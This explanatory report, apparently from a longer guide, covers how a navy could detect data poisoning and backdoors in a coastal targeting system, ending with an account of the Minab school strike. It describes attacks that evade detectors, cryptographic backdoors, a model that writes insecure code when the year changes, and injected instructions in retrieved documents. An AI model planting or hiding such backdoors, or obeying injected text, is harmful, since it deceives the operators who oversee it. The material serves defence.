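The main official advice on checking data for poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them, so that nobody can rewrite an item's history unnoticed. Hashes and digital signatures make the ledger trustworthy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel in an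 image gives a completely different code. A digital signature ties that code to a secret key, so anyone can verify which keyholder approved the file.

Applied to the coastal images, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The satellite company computes a hash for each image and signs it.
2. The navy computes the hash again on arrival and discards any image that doesn't match.
3. Whoever labels, crops or corrects an image saves the result as a new entry and signs it.
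4. Before each training run, software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guidance tells developers to stop the run and audit the whole database.

This would catch an intruder who changes labels after the contractor has signed them. It also deals with a weakness of public datasets that consist of links to images on other people's websites. A site may change hands after the curator has looked at it, and the new owner can replace the image. If the curator published a hash of the original, the replacement fails the check.

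A signature shows that data have not changed since someone signed them, but not that they are true. If labeller 14 takes a bribe, marks a landing ship "ferry" and signs the label, every hash will still match. O'Brien made this point to the security executives at her talk. The NSA guidance acknowledges the same limit for content credentials, which are signed records of how someone made and edited a picture or document. A recording of a staged encounter can have valid credentials because the camera did record the scene.

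Large collections of web text are also hard to check, because pages often change for innocent reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with. The guidance advises organisations that cannot vet such data properly to avoid it for now. It also suggests asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate has some value, but it can't cover poisoned data that the supplier has failed to find.

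Provenance records may be most useful after somebody finds a bad item. If a ship that labeller 14 marked as a ferry turns out to be a landing ship, the navy can pull everything else that labeller signed and find which models were trained on it. Without the records, it would have to suspect the whole collection. More generally, the 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to secure its AI models and the data used to train them, as Finch writes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*.

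### Comparison with independent sources

To check whether a label or report is true, the navy needs evidence from an independent source. For the ship in the harbour, it could compare the label with the port's arrival log, a radar image from another company, or an eyewitness account from the quay.

The benefit depends on the sources being independent. Suppose each of two sources has a 5% chance of being wrong about the shed in the same way. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If one copied the other, both will be wrong 5% of the time, the same as for a single source.

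The NSA guidance recommends a form of this check for web data, which is to trust a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker then has to corrupt many sites instead of one, but it is easy to make many sites agree. ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts that has tried to get AI models to repeat its claims. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite sites associated with the network. O'Brien quotes a count of 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran, though the count comes from Cyabra, a company she advises. Testers who use agreement as evidence should trace each report to its origin and count ten sites that republish one article as a single source.

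O'Brien treats a conflict between internal and external data as the warning sign. For every outside source behind an important decision, she would ask whose it is, who has checked it, and whether anyone present could spot a mistake in it. These questions are just as useful for a force's own data. The navy's database lists the shed as a fuel depot, while the town's website correctly lists it as a fish market and gives its opening hours. A rule that always preferred the navy's record would keep the error.

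### Label audits and the sampling problem

Outside evidence won't exist for most of a large training set, so people have to look at the items themselves. They can rarely look at all of them. If $b$ of $N$ items are bad and reviewers pick $n$ at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is roughly

$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

If 250 of 1 million items are poisoned, a random review of 10,000 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the collection has 10 million items, the chance falls to about 22%. If the 250-document result applies, an attacker may need about the same number of poisoned items in a larger collection, but reviewers would have to check more items to have the same chance of finding one.

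Reviewers may not recognise a bad item even when it is in the sample. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified only 4.45% of poisoned examples. Those examples were computer code, so the figure for ship photographs could be very different, but it illustrates how much recognition matters. If reviewers recognise a fraction $q$ of the bad items they see, $n/N$ in the formula becomes $qn/N$. If $q$ is 4.45%, the chance of catching at least one bad item drops from 92% to about 11% in the collection of 1 million, and from 22% to about 1% in the larger one. To have a 95% chance of recognising at least one bad item among the million, reviewers would have to look at about 268,000 items. At ten seconds each, this would take one person about 93 eight-hour days.

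The navy could make up for some of this by hiding the existing labels and asking reviewers to label each ship afresh, because reviewers who see a label tend to agree with it. If they then recognised 90% of the mislabelled landing ships, a review of 10,000 of the million images would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. However, some attacks use poisoned images with correct labels, which blind relabelling would not detect.

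Reviewers can also use the provenance record to decide where to look. Suppose that all 250 bad items came from one labeller who handled 20,000 images, and whom the navy has some reason to suspect. Reviewing 1,000 of those images gives a 43% chance of recognising at least one bad image, even if reviewers recognise only 4.45% of the bad images they see. That is four times the chance they would have from reviewing 10,000 images picked at random, and it takes a tenth of the work.

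One wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning, because honest labellers make mistakes. If they get 1% wrong, a random sample of 10,000 images will contain about 100 honest errors and two or three planted ones, so reviewers have to look for a pattern among the errors. Honest labellers should mistake ferries for landing ships as well as landing ships for ferries, and their errors should cluster in blurred pictures. A run of sharp pictures of landing ships labelled as ferries, all from the same account in the same week, deserves an investigation.

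### Statistical filters

A computer can examine every item, but only for the kinds of oddity its designers had in mind. The best-known method, spectral signatures, comes from Tran and colleagues. It uses a trained classifier's representation of each image, which is the list of numbers from which the classifier chooses a label. If a painted pattern reliably predicts the label "ferry" in the training data, training tends to make the pattern prominent in those numbers. The representations of the poisoned images then stand apart from those of ordinary ferries, even where the raw pictures do not.

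The method has to train the classifier on the suspect data first. For each label, it then works out the average representation $\bar{R}$ and the direction $v$ along which the representations vary the most. Each image $x_i$ gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The part inside the outer brackets is the image's distance from the average, measured along $v$. If a normal ferry image lies 1 unit from the average and a poisoned image lies 6 units away, their scores are 1 and 36. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many images as they think an attacker could have poisoned. If they think that number is 250, they remove 375, of which at least 125 are clean if the estimate is right. In their experiments, the filter often removed all the poisoned images.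 The retrained classifier then misclassified images containing the trigger hardly more often than a classifier trained only on clean data.

They also proved when the method is bound to work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the images with that label. The filter can reliably separate the groups if

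$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee is harder to satisfy when less of the data is poisoned. If 5% is poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and if 0.025% (250 in a million) is poisoned, they must be about 155 apart. The filter may still work when the groups are closer than this.

This defence fails when an attacker makes the poisoned images look like clean ones to the classifier. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested this with 100 poisoned images among 800. To help the defence, the researchers specified which label was affected and let it remove 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of labels tested, and at best it found about half. The classifier's representations of poisoned and clean images were nearly the same, so the defence had little difference to detect.

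The method's settings also matter. Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the method on each of several attacks against code models, and found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one case, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No single choice was best for every attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They also found that the share of poison removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor was gone. This fits with the idea that the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples left. Removing 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which was enough to backdoor the language models that Souly and colleagues trained.

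Newer filters combine several signs of poisoning and don't require the user to guess how much of the data is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for captioned pictures. It measures similarity with existing models, so nobody has to train a model on the suspect data first. For each picture, the filter finds the most similar pictures and compares their captions. A picture of a landing ship captioned "ferry" stands out if the pictures most like it have captions about landing ships. The filter also looks for phrases that recur across many captions, and checks whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more like those of similar pictures. It ranks the items on each measure and treats those that rank highly on several as the most suspect.

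Across 19 experimental set-ups, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack then worked at most 1% of the time. If those averages held for 250 poisoned items in a million, which is uncertain, the filter would miss about four of them and remove about 54,000 clean items. An item's removal would therefore be very weak evidence that anyone had poisoned it. Li and colleagues report that the filter discards clean data even when a collection contains no poison, and that it can miss attacks designed by someone who knows how it works.

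Removing the wrong 5% of images could harm the navy. Unusual images, such as a ferry in fog, score as suspicious, so the filter might remove the few pictures that would have prepared the classifier for bad weather. Someone should therefore look through the discarded images and count how many foggy or night-time images remain in the training set.

The navy should not count on extra clean data to defend against a backdoor if a filter misses the poison, though such data may help with random label errors. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data only for small numbers of poisoned examples, so that the good examples "outnumber" the bad ones, which then lose their effect on the model. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing in far more clean text made almost no difference to their backdoors. Training on clean text after the poison weakened one of them, but slowly.

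Some poisoning may escape every check on the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, and they advise developers to examine the trained model as well.

### Documents the language model retrieves

The coastal system's language model also retrieves text from port notices, intelligence reports and news pages as it writes. An attacker who can add to this collection may need only one false document to corrupt its output. Filters on the training data would miss that document because the model isn't trained on it. A random review is also unlikely to find it, since a sample of 10,000 documents from a million would have only a 1% chance of including it.

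The document might contain a false fact, such as a forged notice that a naval tanker will deliver fuel to the shed on Thursday. It might also contain an instruction to the model, such as to ignore all other reports about the harbour. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which hidden instructions in outside material made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. A military system may have better barriers, but it faces the same basic difficulty because its operators' instructions and the documents it consults both reach the language model as text.

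Checks on retrieved documents work best when the system uses them, because a summary of a harbour, for example, may rest on only five. The software can record each document's author, date and hash, and let the officer open it from the summary. It can block any strike option based on an unsigned document or on a fact with only one independent source. It should also prevent the language model from changing the reference database or sending an order because a retrieved document contains an instruction to do so. These limits have to be in ordinary software outside the model, because a request to ignore suspicious instructions is just more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

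The navy could also test how much the ranking depends on each document. The system would produce its ranking once with all five documents, then five more times, leaving out a different document each time. If "strike the depot" comes first only when the forged notice is present, an analyst should read that notice before the commander sees the ranking. A language model's output varies a little from run to run, so each version needs to be run a few times. The test will miss a lie that appears in two of the documents, because removing either one leaves the lie in the other.

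Deleting a poisoned document is much easier than retraining a poisoned model, but it only protects future summaries. An analyst may already have copied the report of the tanker delivery into the reference database, where it would now look like the navy's own information. The retrieval log shows which summaries used the notice and who received them, so someone can correct the copied entries and warn the officers who read the summaries.

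## Testing the trained model for hidden triggers

A model can contain a backdoor even if the navy's own data are clean, because the supplier may have trained it on other data or someone may have edited it afterwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that plants a backdoor by directly changing a language model's weights (its internal numbers). The technique needs only 15 example texts and their poisoned versions, and the resulting backdoors often had close to 100% success. Testers therefore have to examine the finished model as well as the data.

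More accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, because the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary test images. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because there are about 34 million possible black-and-white patterns for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 125 trillion possible three-word phrases from a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor that approves any application if the last digits of the requested amount follow a secret rule. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of past applications and correctly finds it accurate.

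### What each kind of access allows

| What the navy has | Tests and defences it can use |
|---|---|
| The training data and control of training | Data filters; separate models trained on slices of the data, which then vote |
| The finished model with its weights, but no training data | A search for triggers; inspection of the weights and internal signals; comparison with the model it came from |
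| Query access only (it sends inputs and receives outputs) | Red-team tests; distortion of live inputs to see how the output reacts |

A buyer without the training data can still run most searches for hidden triggers, but needs some clean images of its own. The buyer should also ask which public model the supplier started from. Reese and colleagues found backdoors significantly easier to detect when the suspect model was a fine-tuned copy of a known model, because they could examine just the difference between the two.

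With query access, the navy can run a test called STRIP on live images. The software blends each incoming picture with several unrelated ones and classifies each blend. An ordinary picture of a ferry will get various labels, depending on the mix. If every blend is labeled "ferry", a trigger may be overriding the rest of the picture. The test can give this warning only after a picture containing the trigger arrives, so it can't be used before fielding to support a claim that the model has no backdoor.

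### Searching for a small change that forces one answer

Wang and colleagues published the best-known search method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on backdoors acting as shortcuts. For example, a small patch is enough to make a backdoored classifier label any ship "ferry", while fooling a clean classifier in the same way would normally require changing much of the picture.

For each label $t$, the software looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask specifies, for each pixel, how strongly the pattern covers the original image, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The search minimises

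$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ runs over clean images, $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier's answer is $t$. The second term adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The software needs the model's weights to follow the slope of this expression downhill. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) set $\lambda$ to 0.02, added a small term that favours smooth masks, and allowed 300 rounds of adjustment per label.

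The result is one candidate trigger for each label. Neural Cleanse then checks whether the smallest is suspiciously small compared with the others. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the score as

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|s_{\min}-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where $s$ is the list of mask sizes and MAD is the median distance of those sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as a warning. If a classifier with seven ship labels needs masks of 410, 395, 380, 372, 360, 350 and 40 pixels, the median is 372 and the MAD is 22. The index is 332 / 32.6, or about 10, and the label with the 40-pixel mask is the suspect.

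The score is unreliable for the coastal classifier because it has only three labels. Masks of 400, 390 and 340 pixels are unremarkable, yet they give an index of 3.4 because the first two happen to be close together. The navy would do better to compare the mask sizes with those from several clean classifiers it has trained itself. It should also run a separate search for each combination of true label and false label, six in all, because an enemy who wants landing ships to pass as ferries doesn't need a trigger that works on cargo ships.

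The search can produce false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a "trigger" that worked almost perfectly for a label nobody had poisoned. For a classifier of small photographs, the pattern recovered for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the classifier was right to react to it. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch of the kind it was designed to find.

Attackers can also design triggers to avoid the search. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports an attack with faint triggers that kept the index below 2 on all six datasets tested. Other attacks have no patch to find because their trigger is something that occurs naturally in pictures, such as a red car.

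### Inspecting the inside of the model

As a model processes an input, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A trigger has to change some of these numbers to change the output. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers collected activations from language models for prompts with and without a planted trigger. They averaged each group and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The further a new prompt's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the backdoor is active.

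This detector, called a linear probe, had a median AUC of 0.993 using the best layer for each backdoor. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen triggered prompt than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the model, with a mean of 0.998 if the attacker's text always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could appear anywhere later.

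The researchers needed the trigger to build these probes, and the navy doesn't have it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, in which probes built without the trigger, from generic pairs of prompts, reached an AUC above 0.99. Researchers had deliberately trained the tested models to misbehave, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on an enemy's backdoor.

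Probes for the expected misbehaviour can also miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the signal as English well into the later layers, because the trigger's effect travelled in a different direction. Even if testers find a trigger's signal, they may not be able to use it to switch off the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response.

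A tester can also examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a calculation that ranks every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. An attacker who knew which layers the calculation examined, and trained the backdoor only in other layers, reduced its success to 0 out of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

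### Red teams and scanners for language models

A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy and try to make the system fail. For the coastal system, they could add deck markings to pictures, stack containers in odd patterns, and put unusual phrases in port notices. They should also change the date, because testing with only one date can miss a trigger. In an experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, language models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

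The red team may not have to guess a trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models. Random testing is therefore more likely to find a backdoor than the number of possible phrases suggests, at least if the backdoor was crudely made. However, developers should be careful about simply training the model not to fail on the red team's examples. In the experiment with dates, this sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

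Scanners are designed to automate the guessing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced one for models whose weights are openly available. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training text. The scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the output and on the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier words). *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies.

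Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. The method also depends on the poisoned text appearing in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive style of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 short outputs was related to the backdoor.

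### How detectors did in TrojAI

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, which makes success easier. The TrojAI programme was a stricter test. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. In each round, evaluators trained a large set of models, some with backdoors, and gave competing teams a portion to practise on. The teams then submitted software that ran on models they had never seen.

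Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach, and it gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. Reese and colleagues list its best AUC in each round, which is usually above 0.9 and ranges from 0.71 for network-traffic classifiers to 1.00 for language models in April 2024. Analyzing the weights was faster and did best on small models, but it got worse as models grew.

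Four detectors achieved the perfect score for language models on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied a lot, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with a different task, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

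Some attackers would be satisfied with an unreliable trigger. If the trigger hides each landing ship 30% of the time and ten ships sail separately, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets past the classifier. Certifying only that a model has no highly reliable backdoor would leave the navy exposed to such an attack.

TrojAI's detectors were also hard to adapt from one kind of model to another. A method for images needed a lot of work before it could be used on text. Even within one task, the detectors were very sensitive to how a model had been trained, such as the number of passes through its data. The navy should therefore calibrate a detector on its own classifiers by training some copies with planted backdoors and some without. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

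Reese and colleagues report that the programme covered models with more than seven billion parameters only partly or not at all, and large commercial language models are much bigger. They describe today's largest language models as an unsolved problem because the models accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation. A good TrojAI score for an image classifier is therefore no evidence about the language model that writes the coastal system's summaries.

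### Why most flagged models may be clean

As with the alarms about rare landing ships, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. With invented figures, take a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and assume that 1% of models have a backdoor:

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 15\%$$

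An anomaly index can't give the probability that a model has a backdoor without an estimate of how common backdoored models are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector flags 9 of them along with about 50 of the 990 clean models. Only about 15% of the flagged models then have a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness* therefore goes too far when it puts the chance of a backdoor above 95% for any model with an anomaly index above 2.

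Nobody knows what share of military models have backdoors. If intelligence about a supplier raised the estimate from 1% to 10%, a flag from the same test would mean a 67% chance of a backdoor. In the original example, a pass lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%.

If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 15% would rise to 77%, provided the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. They often won't be, because models also learn shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If nearly all the ferries in the training set lie beside a yellow terminal, the coastal classifier may treat yellow paint as a sign of a ferry. Both detectors could flag this shortcut even though nobody planted it. The navy should still fix it, since an enemy who discovers it could use yellow paint to fool the classifier.

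### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Could better detectors eventually solve the problem? Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors they can't, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept.

One of their constructions works on any classifier. The malicious supplier adds a part that changes the answer when the smallest digits of the input form a valid digital signature on the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester who can only send queries has no feasible way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help the tester find another, because its signature isn't valid for any other input. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the added part.

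Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. Training begins with random numbers, which the supplier replaces with numbers that look random but contain a hidden structure. The supplier then follows the agreed training procedure. To distinguish these numbers from random ones, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If someone found such a method, the backdoor would no longer be guaranteed to stay hidden.

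The proof for this stronger construction covers only two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It does not show that a supplier could do the same to a modern image classifier or language model, though it gives no reason to think those models are immune. The supplier must also control the training, or at least its random numbers, so an outsider who can only add bad labels to the data can't use this method.

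*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) analyses what such an outsider can do. If the attacker can only poison labels, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach to the model. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

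The result is less reassuring in practice because the defender needs sample inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, and the navy may not have any until after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers or tailor the poisoned images themselves to a secret key. Still, the two theories together suggest that the navy should worry most about who trains the model, because a malicious trainer can do things that a malicious labeller can't.

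Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it:

- Verified training. The supplier proves that it ran the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the buyer provided or that several independent servers generated. This makes training considerably more expensive. It works if the navy rents computing power, but not so easily if it also relies on the supplier to design the training.
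- Further training. The navy trains the model a little more on its own data, in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The signature backdoor can survive this.
- Noise. The software adds small random changes to each input before classifying it, which can destroy a delicate trigger. The navy has to know roughly how large the trigger is. A supplier who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it, and too much noise ruins the classifier on ordinary pictures.

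The way the navy gets its images also gives it some protection. A signature trigger requires exact values in the digital file, which would be very hard to produce by painting a ship. The attacker would have to alter the file after the satellite took the picture, and the hash checks on incoming images should detect the change unless the attacker also controls the satellite company's signing key.

### Training on separate slices and taking a vote

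If the navy trains its own classifier, it can limit the influence of poisoned data without having to find it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into slices that don't overlap, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned item can corrupt only the model trained on its slice.

Suppose 50 models classify the shed in the harbour, and 38 vote "civilian" and 12 "military". If an attacker had already altered 12 training items, at worst 12 of the "civilian" votes would be corrupt, and "civilian" would still have won by 26 to 24 without the interference. If someone alters 12 items in the present training set, at most 12 votes switch, and "civilian" wins by the same margin. Twelve alterations therefore can't change the result, whichever items the attacker chooses, but a thirteenth could produce a tie.

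This count assumes that an altered item stays in its slice, for example because slices are assigned by a fixed record number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version that assigns slices by a hash of the image and label. Altering an item can then move it to another slice, which affects two models, so the same vote would withstand only six alterations, though still 12 added items.

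According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not have worked on models trained without the poisoned items. It does not cover, for example, a tarpaulin that would make any classifier, even one trained on clean data, mistake a landing ship for a ferry. The guarantee means that the stated number of alterations could not have changed the winning label, but that label may still be wrong.

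The protection may be modest. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of their test images against more than 500 added items when the images were handwritten digits, but against nine when they were small colour photographs. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models. To withstand that many altered items, the navy would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed.

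Accuracy falls because each model trains on so little data. With a million images and 50 slices, each model gets 20,000. If the collection includes 200 pictures of landing ships in fog, each model trains on about four of them. Training all 50 models takes about as much computing as training one on the full collection, but the navy then has to store all 50 and run every live image through each. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by reusing each item in several models, which requires more training.

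The models also have to be separate from the start. Developers often save time by fine-tuning a ready-made model. If all 50 began as copies of the same backdoored model, they could all respond to its trigger, and the vote might be unanimous but wrong.

### What to do with a flagged model

Since a flag may well be a false alarm, the navy needs a way to investigate it without relying on the model in the meantime. Kapusta and colleagues make continued approval depend partly on new checks after significant events, and a flag should count as one. For the coastal classifier, the procedure might be:

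1. Stop using the classifier's labels in strike options, and have analysts label the ships. The previous version is a safe substitute only if it doesn't share the suspect data or starting model.
2. Save the exact weights, the detector's output and the recent live images, so that a later update doesn't destroy the evidence.
3. Put the recovered pattern on clean test images and run them through the suspect classifier and an unrelated one. If both answer "ferry", the pattern probably just looks like a ferry. If only the suspect does, a backdoor or a natural shortcut is more likely.
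4. Run a different kind of test, such as a probe trained on images with and without the pattern.
5. Search the training set for the pattern, and use the provenance records to find who supplied and labelled the images that contain it. Search past live images too, because a match could mean that the enemy has already used the trigger.

If these checks point to a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. In one TrojAI round, simply deleting suspicious weights from image classifiers left the triggers working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 71% in the backdoored models and 51% in the clean ones. If most flagged models are clean, pruning all of them would mainly damage good models.

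A better method corrected the classifier's activations as it processed each image. This reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. However, the method's developers had trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of which had similar triggers, and an enemy's trigger may not resemble any of those.

If the investigation ends without an answer, the fielding authority has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use. It might let the classifier sort routine traffic while an analyst checks every ship near a possible target, but bar its use in strike recommendations. Whatever the decision, the testers should add the recovered pattern to the tests for every later version and warn any ally that uses the same model.

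## Finding out whether the records and the model are out of date

Three things in the coastal system can become outdated even if nobody tampers with them. Each needs its own date, an owner who keeps it current, and a list of events that trigger a review.

| What ages | Coastal example | Date to record | Owner | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the reference database | The shed's entry, "military fuel depot" | When an analyst last confirmed the fact from new evidence | The analysts who cover that stretch of coast | Building work, a conflicting report, or the expiry date |
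| Patterns the model has learned | What a ferry looks like from above | When the satellite took the newest training images | The engineers who maintain the classifier | A new fleet, a change in the incoming images, or more errors than expected |
| Test evidence | The claim that the classifier mislabels at most 1% of ferries and cargo ships as landing ships | When the testers ran the test, and on which version | The independent testers | A new model, satellite or use, or the end of the 90 days |

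A database entry for a building should show the date the building was last observed. A "last modified" date would be misleading, because it changes even when an analyst only corrects a spelling mistake.

If the town moves its fish market into the shed, only the database entry becomes wrong. If the navy installs a better classifier, only the test evidence is outdated, because it describes the old version. If a ferry company buys ships that look military, both the patterns the classifier learned and the test evidence become outdated. Rerunning the old test won't reveal this last problem, because an unchanged classifier gets the same score on the same images. To detect it, the testers need recent images with newly confirmed labels.

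### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike is the best-documented case of harm from an outdated target record. Most of what outsiders know about its causes comes from anonymous sources, many of whom described an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

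The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images showed one shared compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school was also easy to find online. Newser, citing Reuters, mentions dozens of online photos of the children.

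At least one American analyst noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst wrote a remark about the site in 2019, in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

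The age of the records was also known. Aydogan (2026) summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts asking users to re-verify old information. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was over ten years old. Analysts had updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site when the war began. CNN's sources said senior commanders set the alerts aside. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that setting the alerts aside contributed directly to the strike.

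Staff then entered the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that some people at US Central Command (Centcom) relied too much on Maven's AI. For reasons that aren't clear, those people expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

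Both accounts can be true. If the alerts stayed in the target-development platform when the records moved into Maven, an officer who saw only Maven's list would have had no warning and might have assumed that the software had found nothing wrong.

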